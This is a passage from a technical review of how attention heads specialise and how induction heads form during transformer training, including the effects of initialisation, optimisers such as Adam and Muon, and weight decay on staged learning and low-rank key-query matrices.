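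The compensation also appeared in a simplified transformer trained on the original prediction task. As one head moved to the second group, the value-output matrices of the other two became negatively aligned with that group's matrix. When another head moved to the third group, the value-output matrix of the last head on the first group became negatively aligned with the third group's matrix. This compensation supports the theory better than the stages alone, which many mechanisms could produce.

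### Identical heads, equal positions and spare heads

If two heads start with exactly the same weights, they receive the same gradient at every step and never separate. Random training batches don't change this, because both heads are trained on the same batch. Together they are equivalent to one head with a doubled value-output matrix. Yüksel and colleagues tested this in their simplified transformer, which had three heads and six positions in groups of two. When all attention weights and value-output matrices started at zero, the model learned one pattern and made no further progress.

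*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes head specialisation as symmetry breaking, a term from physics for the way interchangeable parts come to differ. The heads need some initial difference, but it can be of any size. In the experiment, smaller differences slowed learning but did not prevent the later stages.

If the two positions are equally useful ($m_1=m_2$), a pattern shared by all heads removes the same amount of error however it splits attention between them. Training therefore favors neither position once the value-output matrices have adjusted. Before that, the position with slightly more attention gains attention faster, so a chance lead widens.

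The theorems require distinct importances, so they do not cover equal ones. In the six-position experiment with equal importances, the model learned in two stages instead of three, first one group and then the other two together. When each group was 1.3 times as important as the next, three stages appeared but partly overlapped, and at 1.5 times they were more distinct. Unequal importance therefore separates the later departures, but a first shared stage occurs without it.

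**More heads than positions.** Suppose there are five heads and three useful positions. The theory assumes that after each departure, the remaining heads continue to share the first position. Two heads would therefore take the second and third positions, and the other three would each supply a third of $M_1$. None of those three would be idle, since removing one without retraining would take away a third of the most important contribution.

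A softmax head cannot turn off by attending to nothing, because its attention weights must sum to one. Its value-output matrix would have to shrink to zero instead, and once the predictions are correct, the loss does not push the matrix toward zero. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a multi-head version of single-location regression and examines alternatives to the softmax that allow surplus heads to deactivate.

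Yüksel and colleagues trained four heads on three groups, and the model still learned in stages. But the groups overlapped, so they could be divided in several ways, and the run doesn't clearly show what a spare head does.

### How the amount of data limits the stages

Yüksel and colleagues observed fewer stages when they trained on fewer sequences. With 600 sequences, the model attended mostly to the two most important groups and little to the third, even after it had begun to overfit. The model with the lowest validation loss therefore behaved like one with a shorter context.

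Scarce data can prevent only the later stages. It does not cause the staging, which also appeared when every training step used new sequences. If a pattern is missing, training may have stopped too soon, or the data may have contained too little evidence for it. Longer training would help only in the first case.

Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, found that heads specialised in syntactic relations emerge in the language model BERT as the training dataset grows. In a solvable model of multi-head attention, they showed that specialisation is a phase transition in the amount of data, where the behaviour of the test error changes abruptly. Depending on the data and the regularisation, heads can recover weaker features one after another as data increases, or they can first come to differ in ways that carry no information, so a difference between two heads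 does not prove that either has learned something useful.

### Competition between heads and between solutions

Yüksel and colleagues distinguish competition between heads from competition between algorithms for the same task. In their model, the heads have the same inputs and possible outputs, and swapping all the weights of two heads leaves every prediction unchanged. Small initial differences determine which head leaves first, but which one it is has no effect on how well the trained model generalises.

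Different algorithms may produce the same outputs on the training data but different outputs on other data. In another of Zucchet and colleagues' tasks, the model has to find a queried token in its context and return the token paired with it. If the queried pair appears several times, the model can often succeed by returning the most frequent paired token without matching the query, but this shortcut fails when each pair appears only once. Zucchet and colleagues found that moderate repetition sped up learning, but too much led to strategies that generalised poorly.

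An experiment can distinguish the two kinds of competition. Swapping the initial weights of two heads in the same layer should swap their final roles without changing the model's predictions. Changing how often pairs repeat can change which algorithm the model learns, and therefore its predictions on new data.

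## How two attention layers learn an induction head

An induction head finds an earlier copy of a token and returns the token that followed it. To do this, it normally depends on a head in an earlier layer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) links the formation of these heads in language models to a sudden improvement on repeated tokens. In small attention-only models, researchers can work out which part of the circuit forms first and why the change is so abrupt.

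### The circuit on a five-token text

Suppose a model has read "the red fox likes red". An induction head predicts "fox", because "fox" followed "red" the first time.

| Position | Token | Token copied in by the first layer | Match with the query "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | the (it can read only itself) | No |
| 2 | red | the | No |
| 3 | fox | red | Yes |
| 4 | likes | fox | No |
| 5 | red | likes | No |

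The first-layer head is a previous-token head, which attends by position and copies each token's predecessor into the residual stream. Position 3 then holds both "fox" and a copy of "red". At position 5, the second-layer head forms its query from the token "red" and compares it with the copied tokens. Only position 3 matches, and the head passes on that position's own token, "fox".

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the task needs two layers because "fox" and the second "red" share no information at first. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) compared one-layer and two-layer transformers. They generated text from the character-pair statistics of Shakespeare, except that each sequence had a few trigger characters, each always followed by a character chosen at random for that sequence.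 From a trigger's second occurrence onwards, the two-layer model predicted the next character with over 99 per cent accuracy when all sequences used the same triggers, and 95 per cent when the triggers varied. The one-layer model reached about 55 per cent.

### How training finds two parts that need each other

Each head is of little use without the other. If the second layer attends evenly, sharper copying in the first layer does not change which token the model reads. If the first layer attends evenly, every position holds an average of all the tokens before it, and the second layer has almost nothing to match. Training can still begin because this average includes a small contribution from the right token.

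Muşat and colleagues followed this trace in a model that sees $N$ items, each followed by its label, and then one of the items again as a query. The model has to return that item's label. It has merged key-query matrices and no value matrices, and it appends each layer's output to the residual stream instead of adding it. If all weights start at zero, they can move in only 19 directions, however large the model is. In experiments only three of these grew large:

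- $\alpha$, the first-layer score that each label gives to its item
- $\beta$, the second-layer score for a match between the query and a copied item
- $\gamma$, the strength with which the final layer outputs what the second layer reads

Training these three alone gave almost the same loss curve, with a slightly earlier drop.

The output strength $\gamma$ grows first. The second layer initially averages the whole context, which includes the right label, so outputting the average gives a lower loss than outputting nothing. With 10 pairs and orthogonal item and label vectors of length 1, the best $\gamma$ for even attention is 0.91, close to its value of 1 in the finished circuit, but reaching it lowers the loss by only 4 per cent.

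Once $\gamma$ has grown, attending to the correct label would lower the loss. The theorem assumes that the query always repeats the last item. Because a head cannot attend to later positions, the last label is the only label whose first-layer average contains that item. The item makes up about $1/(2N)$ of this average, and the label receives only about $1/(2N)$ of the second layer's attention, so the gradient on $\beta$ shrinks like $1/N^2$. The previous-token score $\alpha$ grows last, since a sharper copy of the previous token helps only when the second layer uses it.

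Muşat and colleagues prove that $\gamma$ passes 1/2 first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$. The time to reach 1/2 is proportional to $N$ for $\gamma$ and to $N^2$ for $\beta$ and $\alpha$. The circuit can still work poorly at that point. With 100 pairs, $\alpha = 1/2$ raises the last label's attention to its item only from 0.50 to 0.82 per cent.

Zucchet and colleagues measured scaling close to the quadratic law on a similar recall task. The length of the plateau grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs made the plateau about 4.8 times as long, compared with 4 times in the theorem. The length also grew as the vocabulary size to the power 0.79. The theorem has no dependence on vocabulary size because every item and label in it has its own orthogonal vector.

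### Weight matrices as memories

Bietti and colleagues reached the same order through a different account, in which each weight matrix stores pairs of vectors. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so a matrix can hold many pairs with little interference:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top, \qquad v_j^\top W u_i \approx \alpha_{ij}$$

Multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ retrieves the vectors $v_j$ stored with it, in proportion to $\alpha_{ij}$. An induction circuit needs three such memories. The first layer's key-query matrix pairs each position with the previous position. The second layer's key-query matrix pairs each token with the first layer's copy of that token. The second layer's output matrix pairs each token with the prediction of that token.

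Gradient descent builds these memories from averages. Let $w_k$ be the output vector for token $k$, $\mu_k$ the average input when $k$ comes next, and $\bar\mu$ the average over all cases. If all $M$ tokens are equally likely to come next, one step of size $\eta$ from a zero matrix gives

$$W = \frac{\eta}{M} \sum_k w_k\,(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^\top$$

Parts of the input unrelated to the next token cancel in the difference $\mu_k - \bar\mu$. When attention is uniform, the output matrix receives an average of the context. When a trigger recurs, the token that followed it before must already be in that context, while other tokens are no more frequent than usual. So $\mu_k$ contains more of token $k$ than $\bar\mu$ does, and the output matrix can learn the right pairs before attention has any structure.

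To test the order of learning, Bietti and colleagues fixed the embeddings, the value matrices and the first layer's output matrix at random values. They then trained the three memories, which are the two key-query matrices and the second layer's output matrix, on sequences of 256 characters, freezing some of them for the first 300 iterations. The key-query matrices learned nothing while the second layer's output matrix was frozen. That output matrix learned its pairs on its own, though the model's predictions stayed poor. The second layer's key-query matrix also learned more easily with the first layer's frozen than the first layer's did with the second layer's frozen.

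The first layer learned to attend to the previous token much faster for the first 64 positions than for later ones. Bietti and colleagues suggest this happens because a match needs only one earlier occurrence of the trigger, and the first occurrence usually comes early. The model can therefore make good predictions even when its previous-token head hasn't fully learned the pattern at later positions.

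Bietti and colleagues also prove that three gradient steps can build the circuit in a simplified setting. They train one matrix per step, first the output matrix, then the second-layer key-query matrix, and then the first-layer key-query matrix. The theorem shows that each step makes the next one possible, but the freezing experiment is better evidence that training naturally follows this order.

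### How the first layer finds the right position

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, showed that the first layer's gradient measures how much each earlier token reveals about the current one, which helps explain why the layer settles on the previous token. In their task, each token depends on at most one earlier token, its parent. The parent's position is the same in every sequence, but each sequence has its own transition probabilities. If the parent is always the previous token, the sequence is a Markov chain and the model learns an induction head.

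The model trains one first-layer score for each pair of positions. Let $\pi(s'|s)$ be the probability that token $s'$ follows parent $s$, and $\mu(s')$ the overall frequency of $s'$ in the sequence. For long sequences, the score gradient has the same form as in a single layer, with the usefulness of position $j$ to position $i$ measured by

$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s'|s)}{\mu(s')}\,P(s_j = s,\, s_i = s')\Big] - 1$$

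When $j$ is the parent of $i$, this equals the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens, which is zero if they are independent and grows as one becomes more informative about the other. A token further back affects the current one only through the parent, so it cannot be more informative than the parent. Nichani and colleagues use this to prove that $g_{ij}$ is largest at the parent.

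Suppose there are two possible tokens. In half of the sequences, each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, and in the other half with probability 0.1. The formula gives these values:

| Steps back from the current token | $g_{ij}$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.26 |

The previous token has the largest value, so its score grows fastest. The values for looking back three or five steps are smaller but still positive, while for even distances the contributions from the repeating and alternating sequences cancel. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) derived a similar bias towards odd distances in a simplified linear model and also saw it in a two-layer transformer shortly before the induction head formed. The bias has no function in the finished circuit, so its appearance during training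 is good evidence that the first layer learns from this kind of gradient.

In their proof, Nichani and colleagues train one layer at a time. They train the first layer with the second layer's key-query matrix fixed at a small multiple of the identity matrix, then fix the first layer and train the second. A multiple of the identity matches each token with itself, so the second layer starts with a weak version of the right solution. If it started at zero, the first layer's gradient would also be zero. The theorem is therefore compatible with the second layer learning first, as in the accounts by Bietti and Muşat.

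Nichani and colleagues also trained less restricted two-layer models, which learned the same weight structure. When a token had several parents, each first-layer head attended to a different parent. The proof does not cover this division, which requires the heads to become different from one another, as in the single-layer models of position learning.

### Simple statistics first

Edelman and colleagues tracked how two-layer attention-only transformers learned an induction head during training. Each sequence came from a new Markov chain with two or three states and random transition probabilities, so a model could learn these only from the context. Training had three stages. The models first gave every token the same probability, then predicted from the frequencies of single tokens in the context, and finally from the frequencies of token pairs, as an induction head does.

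The difference matters for a sequence like "a b a b a a b a". Five of the eight tokens are "a", so single-token frequencies favour "a" as the next token. But "b" followed "a" three times out of four, so pair frequencies favour "b".

A simplified model suggests why the single-token stage comes first. Its first layer has one weight for each distance, and its second has one matrix for matching tokens. Training starts from uniform weights, and the first gradient step moves the second layer towards matching each token with itself. In the first layer, this step mostly favours the current token and barely changes the weight on the previous one. If the second layer is still nearly uniform, the two layers together count the tokens in the context. The first layer begins to favour the previous token only at the second step, because its gradient then reflects the change in the second layer.

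Edelman and colleagues also tested whether the single-token stage helps or delays the final solution. They changed the training chains so that single-token frequencies carried no information. The transformers then learned much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. This suggests that the simpler solution slows training, although the altered chains may also provide a stronger signal about token pairs.

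In a harder version of the task, the next token depended on the previous two. A model with three heads per layer went through four stages, learning three-token statistics in the last one. A model with one head per layer never progressed beyond token-pair statistics.

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain the plateaus between these stages by the shape of the loss. Let $p$ be the true distribution of the next token and $p_\theta$ the model's prediction. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for any weight $\theta_i$ is

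$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \big(p_\theta(k) - p(k)\big)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(k)}{\partial \theta_i}\Big]$$

Suppose the next token depends on the last two tokens, but the model uses only the last one and predicts as well as that token allows. Its errors depend on the ignored token, but they average to zero over that token's possible values. The gradient is therefore zero unless a small change in some weight would make the predictions depend on the ignored token.

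In the solution that Varre and colleagues construct, no single change does this, because the first-layer head that could fetch the ignored token has a value matrix of zero and the second layer gives its output no weight. Changing only one of these has no effect, just as changing one weight has no effect at $u = v = 0$ in the two-weight toy problem. Varre and colleagues prove that the gradient vanishes as the sequences and the weights become infinitely large, and call such solutions near-stationary points. Their bound on the gradient contains the squared error of the frequencies that the model counts in its context. They describe this error as exponentially small in the sequence length, but the squared error of an observed frequency normally shrinks only like one over the length. The gradient still vanishes at this slower rate.

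Varre and colleagues trained a simplified model with two first-layer heads on data where the next token depends on the last two. They used Adam for 16,384 iterations, on sequences of 32 tokens with a vocabulary of five. On the first loss plateau, both heads attended evenly to all earlier tokens. On the second, both attended to the previous token. One head then shifted its attention to the token two steps back, and the loss fell again. The heads in Yüksel and colleagues' single-layer model also shared a pattern before attending to different positions.

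The theory identifies where the plateaus are but does not explain how training leaves one or which one it reaches next. Under some further assumptions, a model that uses only the token two steps back is also near-stationary, and in these data that token is as informative on average as the previous one. The shape of the loss at these points therefore cannot explain why both heads learned to use the previous token first.

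### Clamping parts of the circuit

The gradient accounts mostly use simplified models or train one part at a time. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, instead supplied parts of the circuit ready-made and trained the rest of a two-layer transformer. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with random labels, then a third character from the same class as one of them. The model had to give the label of the matching character. The standard version had 50 character classes and five labels.

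Without intervention, the model's accuracy plateaued at 50 per cent while it guessed between the two labels in the context. This resembles the single-token stage, because the model uses the labels that occurred but does not use what they belong to. The loss then dropped sharply, and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

Singh and colleagues kept one second-layer head active and clamped parts of the computation, meaning they fixed the activations of those parts to a working form throughout training.

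| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| First-layer attention to the previous token | Copying in the first layer, matching, copying to the output | Plateau and drop much as before |
| The whole first-layer computation | Matching and copying to the output | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
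| Copying to the output | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying to the output | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| First layer and matching | Copying to the output | Smooth exponential fall |

The plateau remained even with a perfect previous-token pattern, so learning where to look in the first layer cannot be the only obstacle. The sudden drop disappeared only when a single part was left to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that the drop comes from three parts learning together: the first layer, the match in the second layer, and the copying of the label to the output. They illustrate this with a toy loss that multiplies three trained vectors together. As in the two-weight toy problem, the plateau disappears when only one factor is left to train.

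These three parts roughly correspond to $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in the model of Muşat and colleagues. Clamping shows that the parts slow each other's formation, but it doesn't show the order in which they form without clamping. It also shows that copying to the output, which earlier work had often treated as easy, can be a bottleneck. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of labels, copying took much longer to learn, but matching didn't take much longer. Adding more classes of character slowed only matching. Both changes delayed the drop in the full model, so the timing of the drop alone would not have shown which part was responsible.

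The full model had eight heads in its second layer, and several became induction heads. Removing the strongest one after training still left accuracy at about 98 per cent. Each head could also learn the task as the only active head in its layer, but more slowly. The extra heads therefore speed up learning, even though the finished model hardly needs them.

### Which data favour an induction head

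Singh and colleagues used random labels so that the model could not memorise them. In ordinary data, a model can often either store an answer in its weights or read it from the context. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, studied when a minimal attention-only network trained to classify items learns each method. Three properties of language affect whether a model learns one method, the other or both: burstiness (items recur in clusters), a large number of different items, and very unequal item frequencies. The small network reproduced effects that earlier work had found in larger ones.

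*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) separates burstiness into how often a token recurs in a context and how often the same token follows it again. An induction head needs both, because finding an earlier match helps only if the next token is the same. Muşat and colleagues suggest that burstiness also helps by bringing matching items closer together, which shortens the effective context. By their quadratic law, the head would emerge in a quarter of the time if the effective length were halved, but they have not tested this.

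Reddy also found that the induction head appeared abruptly, and modeled it with three parameters that set the attention scores directly. Muşat and colleagues equate these with their own $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and derive how they grow under gradient descent. Reddy followed the circuit as it formed using progress measures, which are quantities computed from a network's activations during training. Singh and colleagues point out that such measures show only which changes occur together, whereas clamping tests what causes the drop.

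### A jump in the amount of data

A head can also appear abruptly when only one layer has to learn. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a single head whose target at every position is the previous token, which isolates the copying half of the circuit. Their Bayesian theory starts with a prior that favors small weights, updates it on $P$ training sequences, and computes the most probable attention pattern.

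With softmax attention, the most probable pattern jumps from nearly uniform attention to copying at about 300 sequences. The softmax makes a half-formed pattern a poor compromise. In a context of 25 tokens, raising the previous token's score by 1 above the others increases its attention weight from 4 to only 10 per cent. A lead of 3 gives 46 per cent and a lead of 5 gives 86 per cent. If the penalty on large weights grows with the square of the lead, a small lead helps little and a large one is worthwhile only with enough data. Uniform attention and copying are therefore separate local optima near the threshold. They are equally probable at the threshold, and copying is more probable beyond it. Physicists call such a jump a first-order phase transition.

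Linear attention also has a transition, but it is continuous. With very little data, the head does best by attending to almost nothing, which softmax attention cannot do. In the theory, the head begins to attend evenly to all positions at about 23 sequences, and the strength of this pattern grows smoothly from zero. Copying gradually takes over at around 320 sequences. Lavie and colleagues call this change a crossover because no quantity jumps and no new phase transition occurs.

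Models trained with Adam matched the predictions closely for both kinds of attention. Some linear-attention runs stopped at a worse local solution, so Lavie and colleagues reported only those that reached the best one. All the softmax runs reached the best solution. The theory assumes a very wide model and strong regularisation, and the experiments used small vocabularies of random tokens.

The theory compares finished models trained on different amounts of data $P$, so the jump does not by itself predict a sudden drop in the loss during training. In a single run $P$ is fixed, and under gradient flow the weights change continuously. A model trained on 400 sequences could reach the copying pattern quickly or slowly, while one trained on 200 would keep nearly even attention however long it trained. Lavie and colleagues argue that the jump gives no advance warning as data is added, but the pattern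 could still show signs of change within a run.

The task Lavie and colleagues study also rewards the copying head directly, because the correct answer is the previous token. In an induction circuit, better copying lowers the loss only if the second layer uses the copies. Lavie and colleagues leave open whether adding that layer would change the kind of transition.

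## How initialisation, optimiser and weight decay change the dynamics

Nearly all the theorems so far assume very small starting weights, gradient flow and no weight decay. In practice, people start from larger random weights, train with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, and use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. These choices can shorten or remove plateaus and change the order of learning. Weight decay can also lower the rank of key-query matrices for a reason unrelated to small starting weights.

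### Weights that move far and weights that barely move

In the two-weight toy problem with target 1, weights that start at 0.01 must each grow a hundredfold. If they start at $u=10$ and $v=0$, the product reaches its target when $v$ is 0.1 and $u$ has hardly changed. The error shrinks at the rate $u^2+v^2$, which is about 100 from the start, so the loss falls exponentially with no plateau. Researchers call training "rich" when the weights change a lot relative to their starting size, and "lazy" when they barely move. In the lazy regime, the output is nearly a linear function of the small weight changes, so training behaves like linear regression.

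Zhang and colleagues varied the initialisation scale in linear attention from $10^{-6}$ to 0.1 with merged keys and queries, and from 0.02 to 0.8 with separate, rank-one keys and queries. Larger scales shortened the plateaus, and at the largest scale in each sweep the loss fell along a smooth exponential curve. The escape times given earlier imply that the model with separate keys and queries is more sensitive to scale.

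Intermediate scales gave loss curves that mix the two shapes, and Zhang and colleagues think practical initialisations often fall in this range. Placing an initialisation exactly is hard because a matrix can be small by one measure and not by another. For example, a 64 × 768 query matrix whose random entries have a standard deviation of only 0.02 has singular values between about 0.4 and 0.7.

Whether learning happens in stages depends on more than the size of the initial weights. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* describes invariant manifolds, which are sets of weights that gradient flow cannot leave, such as those where one head is zero or two heads are identical. On such a manifold, a layer computes only what a layer with fewer heads could. Stages appear when training starts near a manifold with too few effective heads for the task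 and each escape from a saddle adds only one or a few effective heads. Linear attention with a merged key-query matrix does not meet the first condition, because a single head can already solve the regression task.

In linear attention with separate keys and queries, the heads become active at different times because their starting weights differ. Two simplified heads whose weights follow $dv/dt = v^2$, one starting 25 per cent larger than the other, show the effect of scale.

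| Starting weights | Smaller head's weight when the larger reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.008 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 and 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.67 |

The relative difference is the same in every row, but only the smallest weights leave one head clearly ahead. Adding heads also shortens the plateaus in linear attention, because with more random draws, neighbouring starting values are closer together. In Zucchet and colleagues' softmax transformers, however, more heads slightly lengthened the plateau.

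Large starting weights can still produce stages if they have low rank. In fully connected linear networks without attention that started this way, the loss first fell exponentially and then went through plateaus. When the starting rank in these networks was exactly what the task needed, the whole loss curve was smooth, but the network still learned a low-rank solution, so a smooth curve does not prove that learning is lazy.

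The main evidence for rank growth in ordinary attention is a sweep of initialisation scales in a six-layer vision transformer, in which Boix-Adserà and colleagues saw clearer steps at smaller scales. They multiplied the initial weights of every layer by a common factor, except in the part that maps image patches to tokens. Smaller factors also lowered the stable rank of the change in the key-query matrices at the end of training, averaged over the eight heads in each of layers 1, 3 and 5. Tiny starting weights therefore strengthen the low-rank tendency but are not required for it.

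### Optimisers that even out growth rates

Under gradient flow, weights with larger gradients move faster. Sign gradient descent uses only the sign of each gradient, so it moves every weight at the same speed. For example, with two independent products whose targets are 1 and 0.25, sign descent might change each weight by 0.1 per unit of time.

| Target | Starting weights | Half learned under gradient flow | Half learned under sign descent |
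|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 15.6 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.0001 | 34.1 | 3.5 |

With sign descent, the two products grow together, and the one with the smaller target reaches it first. Smaller initial weights barely delay this growth.

Adam divides a running average of each gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If a gradient stays constant, this ratio is close to 1 or −1, and Adam behaves like sign descent. Noise between batches restores some of the difference in speed between weights with small and large gradients. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, an average gradient of 0.001 moves its weight at about 10 per cent of full speed, and an average gradient of 0.01 at about 71 per cent. This may be partly why Varre and colleagues, among others, still saw stages with Adam.

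*On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* analyses sign gradient descent on a softmax attention head with separate keys and queries. Each input has two tokens. One is a fixed signal vector or its negative, depending on the label, and the other is sparse random noise. The paper divides training into four stages, shown here with step counts from a simulation.

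| Steps | What changes |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The values fit the noise tokens, while keys and queries hardly move |
| 2 to 10 | The query and key responses to each noise token take on matching signs |
| 10 to 40 | The combined noise responses determine the signs of the responses to the signal |
| 40 to 2,000 | The noise token's attention to the signal falls exponentially towards zero, and the remaining noise responses then change sign to match the signal |

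In the second stage, the share of matching signs rose from 52 to 98 per cent. Attention stayed almost even until the last stage, because multiplying queries and keys still slows the growth of the scores. If every weight moves at the same speed from near zero, the effect of the values grows in proportion to time, while the scores grow with the square of time.

The training loss then fell exponentially, but the test loss stayed high because the model had memorised the noise. Adam behaved similarly. The theorem assumes very strong noise, though the paper also finds that noise is not the only cause of the poor generalisation.

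Sign-based updates do not always even out the growth of different directions in a matrix. Suppose the gradient on a 2 × 2 matrix has one direction of strength 1 and another of strength 0.1. If they line up with the coordinate axes, taking signs makes them equally strong. If they lie at 45 degrees to the axes, the gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.55 & 0.45 \\ 0.45 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

All four signs are positive, so the update contains only the stronger direction. Adam could therefore reduce the differences in how quickly directions are learned in one basis and increase them in another. In *Scan and Snap*'s Syn-Small test, Adam also changed which distinct tokens the head favoured.

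Muon's equal-strength updates avoid this dependence on the coordinates. For the linear attention model in which simplified Muon trains all heads at once, Dragutinović and colleagues proved that the model learns a direction with input variance $\lambda$ in a time proportional to $\lambda^{-1/3}$. A direction with variance 0.1 therefore takes about 1.6 times as long to learn as one with variance 0.4, compared with 16 times as long under the $1/\lambda^2$ factor in gradient flow. The proof assumes that the heads' weights start aligned with the input's principal directions.

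Learning everything at once can change what the model learns, as well as how fast. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer softmax transformer on sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers, moving by 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3 each time. When trained with stochastic gradient descent, the model predicted steps of −2, which were absent from training, nearly as well as steps of 2. When trained with Muon, it predicted steps of −2 poorly. The model trained with gradient descent relied more on one head, whereas the Muon model used its heads more equally. Presenting the data in a planned order did not help Muon, but controlling the order in which the weights learned did. This supports the idea that learning in stages helped the model find the shared rule, although the task is small and was chosen to make such a rule useful.

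Goel and colleagues change the growth rates by preconditioning, which means transforming the gradient before each step. Their target is a linear map $\Phi$ of the input $x$. In one attention layer with a residual connection, value matrix $U$ and merged key-query matrix $V$, the long-context loss is, apart from a constant,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big\lVert U\Sigma V^\top\Sigma^{1/2} - (\Phi-I)\Sigma^{1/2}\big\rVert_F^2$$

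where $\Sigma$ is the input covariance. Goel and colleagues change coordinates so that the first term becomes a plain product of two matrices, $\tilde U\tilde V^\top$. Suppose two directions have variances 0.4 and 0.1 and need the same correction to the input. In the original coordinates, their initial growth rates differ by a factor of 16. In the new ones, they differ by a factor of 2.

Gradient descent in these coordinates is called Hera. The convergence proof covers only a variant, Hera-PSD, which keeps certain matrices positive definite. From small random weights, its excess error falls exponentially with the number of steps, down to a level that shrinks roughly as one over the number of training examples. The bound does not worsen with depth, but it holds only if the correction the layers must learn is symmetric and positive definite in suitable coordinates.

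In a small time-series experiment, Hera's test error after the same number of iterations was 98.1 per cent lower than that of AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, and 97.7 per cent lower than Muon's. Hera-PSD's error was 87.7 and 85.1 per cent lower, respectively. The choice of coordinates can therefore matter a great deal for regression, but the experiment did not test whether the heads form the same attention patterns.

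### Weight decay as a separate cause of low rank

Let $\delta$ be the strength of the weight decay. In its simplest form, it adds $\frac{\delta}{2}(\lVert W_Q\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_K\rVert_F^2)$ to the loss. For any way of splitting the key-query matrix into two factors,

$$\lVert W_Q^\top W_K\rVert_* \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert W_Q\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_K\rVert_F^2\big)$$

where the left-hand side is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The two sides are equal when $W_QW_Q^\top = W_KW_K^\top$, and weight decay itself drives training towards this balance. Under gradient flow,

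$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(W_QW_Q^\top - W_KW_K^\top\big) = -2\delta\,\big(W_QW_Q^\top - W_KW_K^\top\big)$$

Without decay the difference is conserved, like $u^2-v^2$ in the toy problem, but with decay it shrinks exponentially to zero, and the penalty becomes $\delta$ times the nuclear norm, however large the starting weights were. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves this for any differentiable loss if the weights stay bounded. It also proves that the two kinds of penalty have matching local minima when the rank of the product is limited in the same way.

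A nuclear-norm penalty can remove weak directions completely. Suppose a matrix has to fit targets $s$ along five independent directions with squared error. With separate factors, each singular value ends at $s-\delta$, or at zero if $s$ is below $\delta$. A merged matrix ends at $s/(1+\delta)$ and keeps every direction. For $\delta = 0.5$:

| Target | Separate matrices | Merged matrix |
|---|---|---|
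| 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Weight decay also changes the training path by lowering a direction's growth rate near zero from $s$ to $s-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, a direction with target 0.25 takes about 1.7 times as long to grow, and one with a target below 0.1 never grows.

Weight decay also stops attention from narrowing indefinitely. In the earlier two-token example, the gap between the scores grew like $\ln t$ without decay. With a decay of 0.01 on the query vector, the gap stops growing at about 3.3, with 96.5 per cent of the attention on the better token.

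Kobayashi and colleagues tested how weight decay affects rank using AdamW, which applies the decay separately from the gradient step. They measured pseudo-rank, the fraction of singular values needed to make up 95 per cent of their sum. Stronger decay on the attention weights lowered the pseudo-rank of both the key-query and value-output matrices. This held in a two-layer attention-only model on a recall task, a 125-million-parameter language model and a vision transformer. Even the usual strength of 0.1 had a noticeable effect in the language model.

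The effect on the language model's performance was small. With the decay on the feed-forward layers fixed at 0.1, perplexity was 11.72 without decay on attention, 11.67 at strength 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25. (Lower perplexity means better predictions.)

Kobayashi and colleagues found that corresponding rows of the key and query matrices in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 had mostly equal norms, as the theory predicts. This is weaker evidence, because similar random starting weights could produce similar norms without weight decay. Equal norms also show only that the weight decay penalty acts as a nuclear norm, not that the resulting rank is low.

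Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, repeated the rank measurements in larger language models. In OLMo-2 models with about 1.5 billion parameters, the pseudo-rank of key-query matrices fell steadily as weight decay increased. A strength of 1.0 roughly halved it, but the default of 0.1 left the matrices nearly full rank. Training length probably doesn't explain the difference from the earlier result, because the key-query matrices in the fully trained public OLMo-2-1B model are also nearly full rank. Value-output matrices stayed close to full rank even at 1.0. The penalty has the same form for both products, so their ranks probably differ because the data support their weaker directions to different degrees.

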